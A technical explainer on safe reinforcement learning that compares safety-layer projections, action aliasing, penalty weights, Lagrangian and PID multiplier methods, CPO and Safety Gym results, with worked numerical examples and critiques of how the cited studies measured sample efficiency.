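A small neural network estimates the sensitivity g from the state. If C is the limit on c, the projection is

λ = max { 0, (g · a + c(s) − C) / (g · g) }, executed action = a − λg

Suppose the drone is at 48 metres and carries a heavy parcel, so each unit of thrust lifts it only half a metre. A proposed thrust of 5 units would take it to 50.5 metres. With g = 0.5, λ is 0.5/0.25 = 2, and the layer executes 5 − 2 × 0.5 = 4 units, which lifts the drone to the 50-metre ceiling.

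The formula is exact for the linear model only if at most one constraint requires a correction at a time. It also covers only the next step, so its correction may come too late for a fast-moving object to stop. Dalal and colleagues compensated by starting corrections some distance before the real boundary.

The layer was tested with DDPG and ten seeds on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball had to follow a target inside a line segment or a cube. In the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls, and it received 1,000 points on arrival and nothing before. The agents with the layer never broke a constraint in the evaluation episodes and converged much faster than those without it. In the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer converged.

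The safety layer probably helped mainly because of the rule that ended an episode at the first violation. Dalal and colleagues say that frequent endings kept the other agents from finding the sparse reward. They did not train a baseline whose episodes continued after a violation, so the results do not show how much the layer would have helped without that rule.

The penalised baseline was also weak in the spaceship tasks. It lost points for flying near a wall, and the researchers tried six widths for the penalty zone but only one penalty size, 1,000 points. In the corridor task, the zones along the two walls together covered 16% to 46% of the width. The plotted returns for the penalised agents were strongly negative, which would be impossible under the original reward, so they must include the penalties and do not show how often those agents reached the target.

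Finally, the learning curves leave out the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that the researchers used to train the sensitivity network. Those episodes also ended at violations, so the zero-violation record covers only later training. On a real system, they would use existing logs instead.

### Why 0.7 looks no better than 0.9

Suppose an action is a single number and the safe limit is 0.6. If the agent proposes 0.7 or 0.9, the layer executes 0.6 both times, an effect called action aliasing. Both proposals lead to the same next state and the same reward, say 1, so the agent can't tell from the data that 0.7 was nearer to the safe set.

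A fixed penalty for each intervention would not tell the two proposals apart either. A penalty of 0.5 would reduce both rewards to 0.5. A penalty equal to the squared size of the correction does distinguish them:

| Proposal | Executed action | Penalty, weight 1 | Reward after penalty | Slope of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.91 | −0.6 |

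The penalty changes the slope from zero to −2(a − 0.6), the derivative of −(a − 0.6)². This is negative above the limit, so reducing the proposal increases the reward, and the slope is steeper for proposals further from the limit.

When an action has several components, projection usually hides only part of the information. Suppose the drone chooses a forward speed and a climb, and the climb may not exceed 2. Then (1, 3) and (1, 5) both become (1, 2), but (3, 5) becomes (3, 2), so the agent can still learn which forward speed is best. If the forward speed also has a limit of 3, then (4, 3) and (6, 5) both become (3, 2), and the agent can't learn from their difference in either component.

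### Inside the environment or inside the policy

A designer can treat the projection as part of the environment or as the last step of the policy. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues compared the two mathematically and in experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They studied actor-critic algorithms, which train one neural network as the policy (the actor) and another to estimate values (the critic).

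If the safety layer is treated as part of the environment, the critic learns the values of proposed actions and the algorithm needs no changes. Treating the layer as part of the policy means that the critic learns the values of executed actions, and the algorithm has to calculate how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one.

The best achievable value of each state is the same whether the projection is treated as part of the agent or part of the environment. In both cases, the agent proposes an action, the layer projects it, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. As with a perfect filter, the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it.

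For some algorithms, even the training updates are the same whether the projection is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), an on-policy algorithm, samples actions from probabilities set by the actor. Its updates use the probability of the proposed action, the rewards and the estimated values of states, which are the same under both treatments. Two A2C agents that differ only in this respect, with the same starting networks and the same random events, will therefore stay identical throughout training.

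DDPG and TD3 work differently because their actors output a single action for each state. They improve the actor by following the critic's gradient, and action aliasing interferes with that gradient in two ways.

Suppose executing an action a earns 1.6 − a, so smaller actions are better, and the actor proposes 0.9. If the safety layer is treated as part of the environment, a perfect critic assigns a value of 1 to every proposal above 0.6, because the layer projects them all to 0.6. The critic's slope there is zero, so the actor gets no signal to lower its proposal. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic.

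With the layer in the policy, the critic correctly estimates a slope of −1 at the executed action, 0.6. To update the actor, the algorithm multiplies this by the rate at which the executed action changes with the proposal:

(slope of the critic) × (change in executed action per change in proposal) = −1 × 0 = 0

The second factor is zero because raising or lowering 0.9 slightly still results in 0.6. For actions with several components, this factor is a matrix called the Jacobian. In the drone example with a limit on the climb only, it is

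| | Proposed speed | Proposed climb |
|---|---|---|
| Executed speed | 1 | 0 |
| Executed climb | 0 | 0 |

The row of zeros makes the matrix rank-deficient, so the gradient loses information about at least one direction. If the forward speed is also at its limit, every entry in the matrix is zero. *Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients* (2026), a study of inventory management, proves that a convex projection never amplifies the gradient passing back through it, so the projection does not make training unstable. But it can reduce the gradient to zero, and *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this can leave the optimisation stuck indefinitely.

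In practice, a trained critic is only approximately flat, and its errors may leave enough slope to update the actor. The zeros in the Jacobian, however, come from the geometry of the projection, so they are present no matter how well the critic has learned. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm when the layer was part of the policy.

### A correct gradient can still be zero

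Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, worked out how to calculate the policy gradient for a projected policy. For actors that output a single action, they showed that the gradient is generally biased unless the algorithm includes the Jacobian of the projection.

Suppose executing action a earns a reward of 0.4 + a, so larger actions earn more. At 0.6 the critic's slope is +1. An algorithm that omits the Jacobian would keep raising the proposal from 0.7 to 0.9 and beyond, although the layer would execute 0.6 every time. The same network chooses actions in other states, so these updates could also change its behaviour where no correction is needed.

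If smaller actions are better, though, the uncorrected slope of −1 happens to push the proposal towards the safe set, while the correct gradient is zero, so removing the bias does not guarantee faster learning.

When an actor chooses actions at random, projection concentrates probability on the boundary of the safe set. If the limit is 0.6 and proposals follow a bell curve centred there, half of them exceed the limit, so half of the executed actions are exactly 0.6. The executed actions then have no ordinary probability density for the algorithm to use. Gros and colleagues proved that the algorithm can instead use the probability of the original proposal, together with the value of the executed action.

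*Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (2025) explains that projection affects the return but not the policy's probability of proposing an action, so the usual gradient formula stays unbiased when applied to the proposed action. *FAITH* applies the same rule to PPO. This also helps explain why, in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, continuous PPO did worse with projection when it recorded executed actions.

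In Q-learning, projection can select the wrong action even if every value estimate is correct. Suppose the action 0.9 has a value of 5, 0.6 has a value of 1 and 0.3 has a value of 3. The agent prefers 0.9, and the layer projects it to 0.6, although 0.3 is also safe and has a higher value. Gros and colleagues recommend choosing the highest-value action within the safe set, which amounts to an action mask. They tested their gradient for random policies in one small simulation without an uncorrected agent for comparison, so the test does not measure any effect on learning speed.

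### Remedies for aliasing

When the safety layer is part of the environment, the usual remedy is the squared-distance penalty from the example above. The agent subtracts this penalty from the reward, so the critic also learns about penalties that an action will cause later.

When the layer is part of the policy, changing the reward cannot fix the Jacobian. Earlier researchers instead added the squared distance directly to the actor's loss. This penalty covers only the current correction, not future ones. It can bring a proposal only to the edge of the safe set, so it doesn't help the actor find better actions inside. For example, if the limit is 0.6 and each update halves the distance to it, a proposal of 0.9 moves to 0.75, then 0.675, but never passes 0.6.

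Markgraf and colleagues proposed a second critic that estimates total future penalties for each proposed action. The actor follows the slope of the ordinary critic through the projection and also moves to reduce the predicted penalties. In their illustrations, this moved the actor into the interior of the safe set. One likely reason is that a neural network smooths out the sharp edge at the boundary.

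### Four tasks and seven training runs

They tested these methods with TD3 and A2C on four tasks:

- balancing a pendulum
- holding a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane
- steering a robot, the "seeker", around three obstacles to a goal
- running a building's battery and heat pump at low cost while keeping the rooms comfortable.

They trained each configuration seven times and tested four penalty weights, from 0.1 to 2. The table shows the average returns of the trained TD3 agents, using the best weight for each remedy. Returns closer to zero are better.

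| Task | Layer in environment | Layer in environment, penalty | Layer in policy | Layer in policy, immediate penalty | Layer in policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Seeker | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the layer in the policy gave much worse results on three of the four tasks. Several of those runs never converged, which also made the results vary widely between runs. The researchers saw no such failures with the layer in the environment, which supports their prediction that aliasing does more harm inside the policy.

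Both remedies for the policy version raised its average return on every task and reduced the convergence problems. In the researchers' statistical tests, at least one remedy always matched or beat the penalised environment version. The remedies had an advantage in the table, because each of their figures is the best result from four weights, while the unmodified versions had no weight to choose.

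The best remedy depended on the task. The penalty critic did better in tasks such as balancing, where safe behaviour was also good behaviour. The immediate penalty did better in the seeker task, where an obstacle always blocked the direct path. The best safe action there was often on the edge of the safe set, and the immediate penalty leads the policy directly to that edge.

A penalty can also be too strong. With the layer in the environment and a penalty weight of 2, the pendulum agent learned to avoid triggering any corrections, but it balanced less well and its return fell to −45.5.

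The unmodified A2C agents had identical average returns in both arrangements, as the theory predicts, but aliasing still affected them. On the pendulum, their average return was −177.1, and the layer intervened about 170 times per test episode. A penalty with a weight of 0.5 raised the return to −24.6 and reduced interventions to about 0.5 per episode. But in the seeker task, even the best penalty lowered A2C's return, from −19.5 to −22.0.

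These experiments compare ways of building a projection layer, but the reported results include no agents trained without one, so they cannot show whether projection makes learning faster or slower than ordinary training. They also focus on final returns instead of the number of steps needed to reach a threshold. Still, a run that never converges never reaches a useful threshold, so the failures with projection inside the policy are evidence of a serious loss of sample efficiency.

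### The cost of differentiating the projection

Putting the layer in the policy also made training 3 to 12 times slower in wall-clock time. For the unmodified version, the factor was about 3.6 in the seeker task, 6 on the pendulum and 12 in the other two. The extra time went into calculating the Jacobian, which is harder when the projection has more complicated constraints. On the quadrotor, the policy version would save time only if it needed less than a twelfth of the steps. Penalising the reward in the environment version took almost no extra time.

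Solving the projection with an explicit formula makes each correction faster. Dalal and colleagues' formula takes only a few arithmetic operations. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) replaces a general solver with explicit formulas that handle several constraints at once, and reports much shorter training iterations in a navigation task. According to that paper, Yang and colleagues limited their filter to a single barrier constraint because solvers were too slow for their training method.

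### Learning around the executed action

The method in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) adds past corrections to the agent's future proposals.

Suppose the policy network outputs 0.9 and the barrier function reduces it by 0.3, to the limit of 0.6. In the next round of training, the agent starts from 0.6 and adds whatever change the policy has learned. About half of random exploration around 0.6 will fall below the limit, where different proposals have different results. The method should therefore reduce aliasing without a penalty, although the researchers did not describe it in those terms. A second neural network approximates the sum of all past corrections, so the program does not have to store every old policy.

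The method also learns how the real system differs from an approximate model. It estimates this error and how uncertain the estimate is, and widens the safety margin where uncertainty is high. As the method collects data, the margin can shrink and the layer can allow more actions.

Cheng and colleagues combined the method with DDPG and with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an on-policy predecessor of PPO. One task was to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright, using a model in which the pendulum's mass and length were both 40% too high. Agents with the layer came close to the best solution very quickly and never left the safe region. Ordinary TRPO and DDPG sometimes found equally good controllers, but more slowly and less reliably. By the end of training, the layer no longer had to correct the agent's actions on the pendulum.

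In the other task, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to save fuel while staying at least 2 metres from its neighbours. TRPO learned faster and performed better with the layer, but DDPG did not find a good policy with or without it. The layer prevented all violations, while nearly every trial without it included a collision.

These results show that an agent with a barrier function and a rough model can learn faster than one with neither. They do not show how much the added corrections contributed, because no experiment included an agent that used the barrier function in the ordinary way. The learning curves also include the layer's direct help. In the more closely matched pendulum experiment of Hamilton and colleagues, a layer sped up PPO but slowed SAC when interventions carried no penalty. The large gains in Cheng and colleagues' study may therefore depend on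 their method or baselines.

### A car that learns to drift

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) trained DDPG agents to guide a simulated car through a controlled skid along a curved path. Every tenth of a second, each agent chose how sharply the car should turn and estimated the road's grip. A separate controller then set the steering and the force on the rear wheels.

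The filter looked ten steps ahead and changed the proposed curvature to keep the car near the path. It also favoured gradual changes in curvature, so it could alter a proposal that was already safe, which a pure projection would not do.

With the filter, the average reward rose sooner and reached a higher level. The agent trained and tested with the filter had a 26% smaller average distance from the path than the agent trained and tested without it. The filter's corrections also shrank during training, even though the agent received no penalty for them. Aliasing evidently did not prevent learning here, but the agent's random exploration also declined over time, which would have reduced the corrections anyway.

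The learning curves are weak evidence about sample efficiency. They are plotted by episode, and episodes lasted up to 180 steps but ended early if the car strayed more than 5 metres from the path. If the filter kept the car on the path for longer, the filtered agent had more experience per episode. Every reward was zero or negative, so an unfiltered agent could limit its losses by leaving the path early. Zhou and colleagues do not state how many training runs the curves represent, and they did not test the unfiltered agent with a filter added.

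Training took 19 hours and 15 minutes with the filter, 15% longer than the 16 hours and 43 minutes without it. Some of the extra time may have come from longer episodes rather than the filter's own calculations. If the average time per episode stayed the same, the filter would shorten training if it reduced the number of episodes needed by more than about 13%. The researchers report that the filtered agent matched the unfiltered agent's performance in fewer episodes, but they don't say how many fewer.

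## Penalties and Lagrange multipliers

A penalty method adds almost no computing time to each step, because it doesn't search for a safe action. But the agent has to learn from experience which actions are unsafe. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO both did worse than shielded agents in the comparison described earlier.

How much experience this takes depends largely on the weight of the penalty.

### A fixed weight sets a threshold

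Suppose a delivery drone can take a shortcut, which earns 10 points but breaks a safety rule on 20% of flights, or a detour, which earns 8 points and is always safe. If each violation costs w points, the shortcut is worth 10 − 0.2w on average. The detour is the better choice only if

8 > 10 − 0.2w, which means w > 10

With a penalty of 9, the shortcut is worth 8.2, so the best policy always takes it and breaks the rule on one flight in five. That is the same violation rate as with no penalty, and further training does not reduce it.

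A penalty just above the threshold makes the detour the better route, but the agent learns this slowly. With w = 11, the shortcut is worth 7.8, only 0.2 less than the detour, while the results of single flights have a standard deviation of 4.4. By the usual sample-size formula, the agent needs about 3,800 flights on the shortcut to detect that difference reliably. With w = 20, it needs about 125.

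A very large penalty causes a different problem, because an untrained agent also makes mistakes on the safe route. If it breaks the rule on 5% of its first detours, a detour is worth 7 points with w = 20 but −42 with w = 1,000. Staying on the launch pad is worth 0, so the agent with the large penalty learns to stay there and never gets the practice that would make its detours safe. In this example, the useful weights lie between 10 and 160.

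Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe both failures in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and point out that a designer cannot tell before training which weight will produce the desired level of safety. The right weight also depends on the units of the reward. If every delivery earned ten times as much, the threshold would rise from 10 to 100.

A penalty weight chosen for one task may not suit another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight weights between 0.3 and 1,000 in five environments. In two of them, agents kept more than 75% of their unpenalised return at weights up to 30. In another, the return was already below that level at a weight of 3.

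### Letting the weight adjust

With a cost budget, there may be no fixed penalty weight that reliably produces the best policy. If the drone may break the rule on 10% of flights, its best policy is to take the shortcut half the time, which earns 9 points on average. But the agent prefers the shortcut on every flight if the penalty is below 10, and the detour on every flight if it is above 10. At exactly 10, both routes and every mixture of them are worth 8 points, so the agent has no reason to choose the right mixture.

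The multiplier method adjusts the weight during training. It starts from a formula called the Lagrangian:

L = J − λ(C − d)

J is the policy's expected return, C its expected cost and d the cost budget. The weight λ is called the Lagrange multiplier and cannot be negative. The method looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible and the multiplier that makes it as small as possible. It repeats three steps:

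1. The agent collects a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the program calculates their average cost C.
2. The program updates the multiplier: λ ← max { 0, λ + η(C − d) }, where η is the step size.
3. The learning algorithm updates the policy to increase J − λC, treating λ as fixed.

If the average cost is 75, the budget is 25 and the step size is 0.01, the multiplier rises by 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. If the cost later falls to 5, the multiplier falls by 0.2 at that update.

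A large multiplier would also make the policy updates too large. To prevent this, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, as does *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to the SafePO software library. This gives the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ), which is one half when λ is 1 and one tenth when λ is 9. A large multiplier can therefore slow learning of the task.

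The method is poorly suited to hard constraints. With a budget of zero, C − d is never negative, so every violation raises the multiplier and it never falls. Even with a positive budget, the usual convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that the agent may therefore go through many policies that break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

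### Why costs oscillate

The multiplier rises as long as the cost is over budget, so it peaks just as the cost comes back within budget. The penalty is then too large, and the agent cuts its costs further than it needs to. The multiplier falls while the cost is under budget, so the penalty is too small by the time the cost climbs back to the budget.

A simple example shows the cycle. Let the budget be 25 and the step size 0.01, and assume that a multiplier of 1 would hold the cost steady. Each policy update lowers the cost by 20 times the amount by which the multiplier exceeds 1, or raises it by 20 times the shortfall. If training starts with a cost of 45 and a multiplier of 1, the results are:

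| Update | Multiplier | Cost | Cost with a proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 25 | 19 |
| 6 | 1.19 | 5 | 19 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 25 | 26 |
| 13 | 0.81 | 45 | 26 |

With the ordinary method, the cost swings between about 5 and 45 indefinitely, and the multiplier peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the cost. Stooke and colleagues saw the same lag in their experiments and recognised it from control engineering, where it is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. An integral controller, like the ordinary multiplier, responds only to the accumulated error.

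They replaced the ordinary update with PID control, which engineers use in devices such as thermostats. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max { 0, K_P(C − d) + K_I I + K_D D }

I is the running total of C − d, with a floor of zero, and D is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three coefficients. The proportional term depends on the current excess, so the penalty starts to fall as soon as the cost does. In the table's last column, a proportional coefficient of 0.02 is enough to damp the cycle. The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is still climbing towards the budget.

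Stooke and colleagues tested this with PPO on simulated robots. When a four-legged robot had to press buttons while avoiding hazards, the ordinary multiplier produced large swings in cost and return. Adding a proportional term damped the swings at all four cost limits, which ranged from 50 to 200. Adding a derivative term as well removed the remaining overshoot.

Making the ordinary multiplier react faster also reduced the swings. Over 40 million steps, a step size of 0.1 kept costs under control, but the agent earned a lower return than with a step size of 0.001 and a proportional term. The fast multiplier kept jumping between almost no penalty and an overwhelming one. The agent could work on its task at every update when the multiplier was steadier.

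Later studies found a less consistent benefit. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two kinds of multiplier on four navigation tasks with a budget of 25, using six seeds. The table shows the best return within the budget and the share of steps over budget after the agent first met it:

| Task | Ordinary: best return | Ordinary: over budget | PID: best return | PID: over budget |
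|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | Budget never met | Budget never met |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

They tried only one set of PID coefficients, without a derivative term. The integral coefficient was 0.0001, compared with a step size of 0.035 for the ordinary multiplier, so the penalty may have grown too slowly on the Goal task. But *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* attributes the oscillations that remain under PID control partly to lag, and reports up to 74% fewer violations with a different controller.

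### Constrained policy optimization and its recovery steps

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) checks the budget at every policy update instead of waiting for a multiplier to catch up. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, designed each update to find the policy that

- has the highest predicted return,
- has a predicted cost within the budget, and
- stays inside a trust region, meaning that its action probabilities differ from the current policy's by no more than a set amount δ.

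The trust region matters because the algorithm makes both predictions from data that the current policy collected, and the predictions become unreliable for policies very different from the current one. If the current cost is 24 and the budget is 25, the update may raise the predicted cost by at most 1.

Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far the true cost can exceed the budget after such an update:

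C ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest expected change in cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy and then returning to the old one. The limit is loose in practice. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140, but if each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100.

An agent that is well over budget may have no policy within the trust region that meets the constraint. The algorithm then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as far as the trust region allows. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) gives the step as

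θ ← θ − α √( 2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b) ) H⁻¹b

The vector θ contains the policy network's parameters, b is the gradient of the cost, and H measures how strongly changes in the parameters affect the action probabilities. If the step fails its checks, the algorithm reduces α until the step passes.

Each recovery step uses a whole batch of experience without trying to improve the return. If the cost is 40, the budget is 25 and each recovery step lowers the cost by 3, the agent needs five of them. With batches of 30,000 environment steps, a size Ray and colleagues used, recovery takes 150,000 environment steps. The agent can still use those batches to improve its value estimates, but its policy may get worse at the task.

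Designers have tried to limit the reward lost during recovery. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) chooses a recovery direction that sacrifices as little reward as possible and prevents frequent switching between recovery and normal updates. *ACPO* (2023) adds the reward gradient to the recovery step.

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, measured how much training can go into reducing costs. They studied CRPO, a simpler method that improves the reward when the agent is within its cost budget and otherwise only lowers the cost. Just 35.6% of CRPO's updates worked on the reward. The figure for their own method, ESPO, was 99.4%, though this includes updates that worked on reward and cost together.

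ESPO also changes how much data it collects for each update. When the cost is near the budget, it compares the direction that would increase the reward with the direction that would reduce the cost. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, the two goals conflict, so ESPO collects a larger batch to find a good compromise. Otherwise it collects a smaller one.

Across five simulated robot tasks, ESPO trained for 5.1 to 7.6 million steps, compared with 8 or 10 million for the other methods, which is 23% to 36% fewer steps depending on the task. These figures are the total lengths of the training runs, not the number of steps each method needed to reach the same return. ESPO generally finished with a higher return despite using less data, which suggests better sample efficiency. But the other methods may have reached their final returns long before their runs ended, so the size of the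 advantage is unknown.

### What Safety Gym showed

The best-known comparison of these methods comes from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks. Three robots (a point robot, a car and a four-legged robot called Doggo) had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, with hazards at two densities. Every episode lasted 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe contact counted as one violation. Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 violations and trained each method with three seeds, for 10 million steps with the two simpler robots and 100 million with Doggo.

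The table shows average results at the end of training, as a fraction of ordinary PPO's. Excess cost is the amount above the budget.

| Method | Return, all 18 tasks | Excess cost, all 18 tasks | Return, Doggo tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

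The multiplier methods nearly met the budget but lost most of the return. CPO kept much more of the return but exceeded the budget on almost every task, which Ray and colleagues attribute to errors in its predictions. This contradicted the original CPO experiments, although Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers. In a later benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), multiplier methods were likewise the safest overall, while CPO-type methods kept more of the reward.

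PPO with a Lagrange multiplier lost more return on tasks with more hazards. It earned 35% of ordinary PPO's return on the tasks with fewer hazards and 13% on those with more.

Ray and colleagues also point out that agents trained with on-policy algorithms such as PPO, TRPO and CPO must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes SAC with a multiplier, an off-policy method, as more sample-efficient than CPO.

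### Slower learning or a lower ceiling

Ordinary PPO received no penalty for unsafe contacts, so its return may be impossible to reach within the budget. A return of 0.24 therefore does not mean that the agent learned at a quarter of the speed.

The drone example separates the two effects. The best average return is 10 without a constraint and 9 when violations are allowed on 10% of flights. If an agent trained under this constraint levels off at 8, it finishes 2 points below the unconstrained optimum. One point is lost to the constraint, and the other is lost because the agent fails to learn the best policy the constraint allows. An experimenter has to know or estimate the best return possible under the constraint to tell these losses apart.

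In a small environment with a known model, linear programming gives the exact maximum return within the cost budget, as Achiam and colleagues note. In larger environments, the experimenter can at least find a lower bound on that maximum. Suppose an unconstrained robot earns 20 points at a safety cost of 100, while a robot that stands still earns nothing and incurs no cost. Using the first policy in a random quarter of episodes and standing still in the rest earns 5 points on average, at an average cost of 25. With a budget of 25, the maximum return is therefore at least 5.

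This reasoning applies to the Doggo tasks, where PPO with a multiplier had a return of 0.00. Ordinary PPO learned to walk and earned a good return. As long as standing still has a cost below the budget of 25 per episode, an agent could have met the budget with a positive return by using ordinary PPO's policy in some episodes and standing still in the rest. A lower ceiling on return therefore cannot explain the result, and the agents must have failed to learn.

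Another way to find a lower bound is to train a different method with the same budget. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, did this on six Safety Gym tasks. Their method multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the total cost expected for the episode, which is the cost so far plus a neural network's prediction of the rest. With a budget of 25, the factor is very nearly

1 − 3^(expected cost − 25)

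It is 0.996 at an expected cost of 20, 0.67 at 24, zero at 25 and −2 at 26. The agent therefore keeps almost its full reward until it is close to the budget. (The formula is meant for positive rewards, since a negative factor would turn a negative reward into a positive one.)

After 10 million steps, this method had a higher return than PPO with a multiplier on all six tasks, and a similar cost. PPO with a multiplier had therefore not reached the highest achievable return on any task, although small gaps could be due to chance because each method had only three runs. The results do not show whether PPO would have caught up with more training.

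Zhang and Guo's ablation gives more direct evidence of slower learning. They compared their full method, in which the budget starts at 50 and falls steadily to 25 over the first 1.5 million steps, with a budget of 25 throughout. Both end with the same budget, so the ceiling on return is the same. On the Goal task with fewer hazards, agents with the strict budget had a much lower return early in training. With more hazards, their return was lower and varied more between runs, and Zhang and Guo conclude that an agent can fail to learn without an early period of leniency. However, the looser budget permits more unsafe contacts at the start.

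Spoor and colleagues found signs of both effects. They trained PPO agents for 10 million steps with 25 different fixed weights on each task, then compared the weight that just met the budget with an automatic multiplier. On the Circle and Goal tasks, the two reached about the same final return. On Button and Push, the automatic multiplier did better, so the agents with the fixed weight had probably not reached the ceiling, although training on Push had not fully converged. The ceiling also matters, because the return rose almost linearly as the researchers relaxed the budget.

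Their learning curves also show why the threshold used to measure learning speed should include safety, as Bista recommends. Return rose faster at first with the automatic multiplier than with the fixed weight, but the agent exceeded its safety budget while this happened and had to correct its behaviour later. Both methods settled after roughly the same number of steps.

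## Safety layers that are themselves learned

A penalised agent learns what is unsafe during its own training, so its learning curve includes the samples it uses to do so. A learned safety layer also needs data, but researchers often collect them before the agent starts training, so the curve leaves them out. If the layer learns alongside the agent, the curve includes its data, but the agent has to train with a layer that keeps changing and is least accurate at the start.

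### Counting the layer's samples

Let L be the number of environment steps it takes to build the layer. An agent needs T₀ steps per task without the layer and T₁ with it. For K tasks, the totals are:

- without the layer: K · T₀
- with the layer: L + K · T₁

The layer pays for itself once K reaches L / (T₀ − T₁).

Suppose a drone's safety layer takes 300,000 steps to build and cuts the training for each delivery route from 200,000 steps to 140,000. The learning curve for one route shows a saving of 30%, but the total including the layer is 440,000 steps, more than twice the 200,000 needed without it. At 60,000 steps saved per route, the layer makes up for the steps used to build it after five routes. After ten, the total is 1.7 million steps instead of 2 million, a saving of 15%. If the layer also needs 20,000 steps of adjustment for every new route, it takes eight routes to make up the initial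 300,000.

L should count only steps taken specifically for the safety layer. Old flight logs add nothing to L, and neither do steps that also train the agent. But an off-policy baseline could learn from the same logs, so a fair comparison gives the baseline either those data or L additional steps.

The omitted samples can be a large part of the total. The filter that Oh and colleagues trained in advance would have to be used on at least 14 tasks like Circle to save as many samples as its training took. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) trained each method for 2 million steps on simulated robots whose mass, friction and gravity changed between episodes. Their shield relied on a model that predicts the robot's next state, which they had trained beforehand on a million steps (1,000 episodes of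 1,000 steps) collected by a fully trained PPO agent. Those steps add 50% to the 2 million. Even without counting the PPO agent's own training, the shield would have to halve the 2 million steps to make up for them on one task.

The study reports a better balance of return and safety at the end of training, but no saving in steps that could offset the extra million steps. The comparison otherwise favors the baselines, which received the true mass, friction and gravity as inputs. Kwon and colleagues list the need for earlier data as a limitation. They also report that an episode took 5% to 45% longer with the full method than with the algorithm it was built on.

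Reusing a learned safety layer works best when its training data comes from a task that had to be learned anyway. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) trains a model of how risky each state is alongside the policy and gives its output to the agent as an extra input. (This model does not block actions, so it is not a safety layer, but its training steps count in the same way.) The researchers trained it on a button-pressing task, froze it and moved it to a task in which the robot had to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. On the second task, CPO learned in significantly fewer steps with the model than without it, even when CPO without the model started from the button-pressing policy. The learning curve for the second task leaves out the steps used to train the model, but those steps were not extra if somebody needed the button-pressing agent anyway.

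A safety layer can also be trained after the task policy. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) first trains a policy to turn objects with a robot hand, then freezes the policy and trains a filter on top of it for about four hours. The filter cannot speed up learning of the task, because that learning is over. But any task performance lost to the filter is easy to see, and the policy never has to adapt to a changing layer.

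### When the layer changes under the agent

An inaccurate layer can allow an unsafe action or block a safe one, and the second mistake is harder to correct. An unsafe action that gets through causes a violation, which reveals the mistake, but the agent never takes a blocked action, so it collects no data that could show the action was safe.

A cautious layer can therefore remain too cautious for a long time. Suppose an action has a 2% risk of failure and the designer allows 5%. The layer permits the action only when the upper end of a 90% confidence interval falls below 5%. With a standard interval based on Hoeffding's inequality, and a measured risk of exactly 2%, that takes

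n = ln(2 / 0.1) / (2 × 0.03²) ≈ 1,660 trials

If the agent can try the action only through random exploration, on 1% of its visits to that state, it needs about 166,000 visits.

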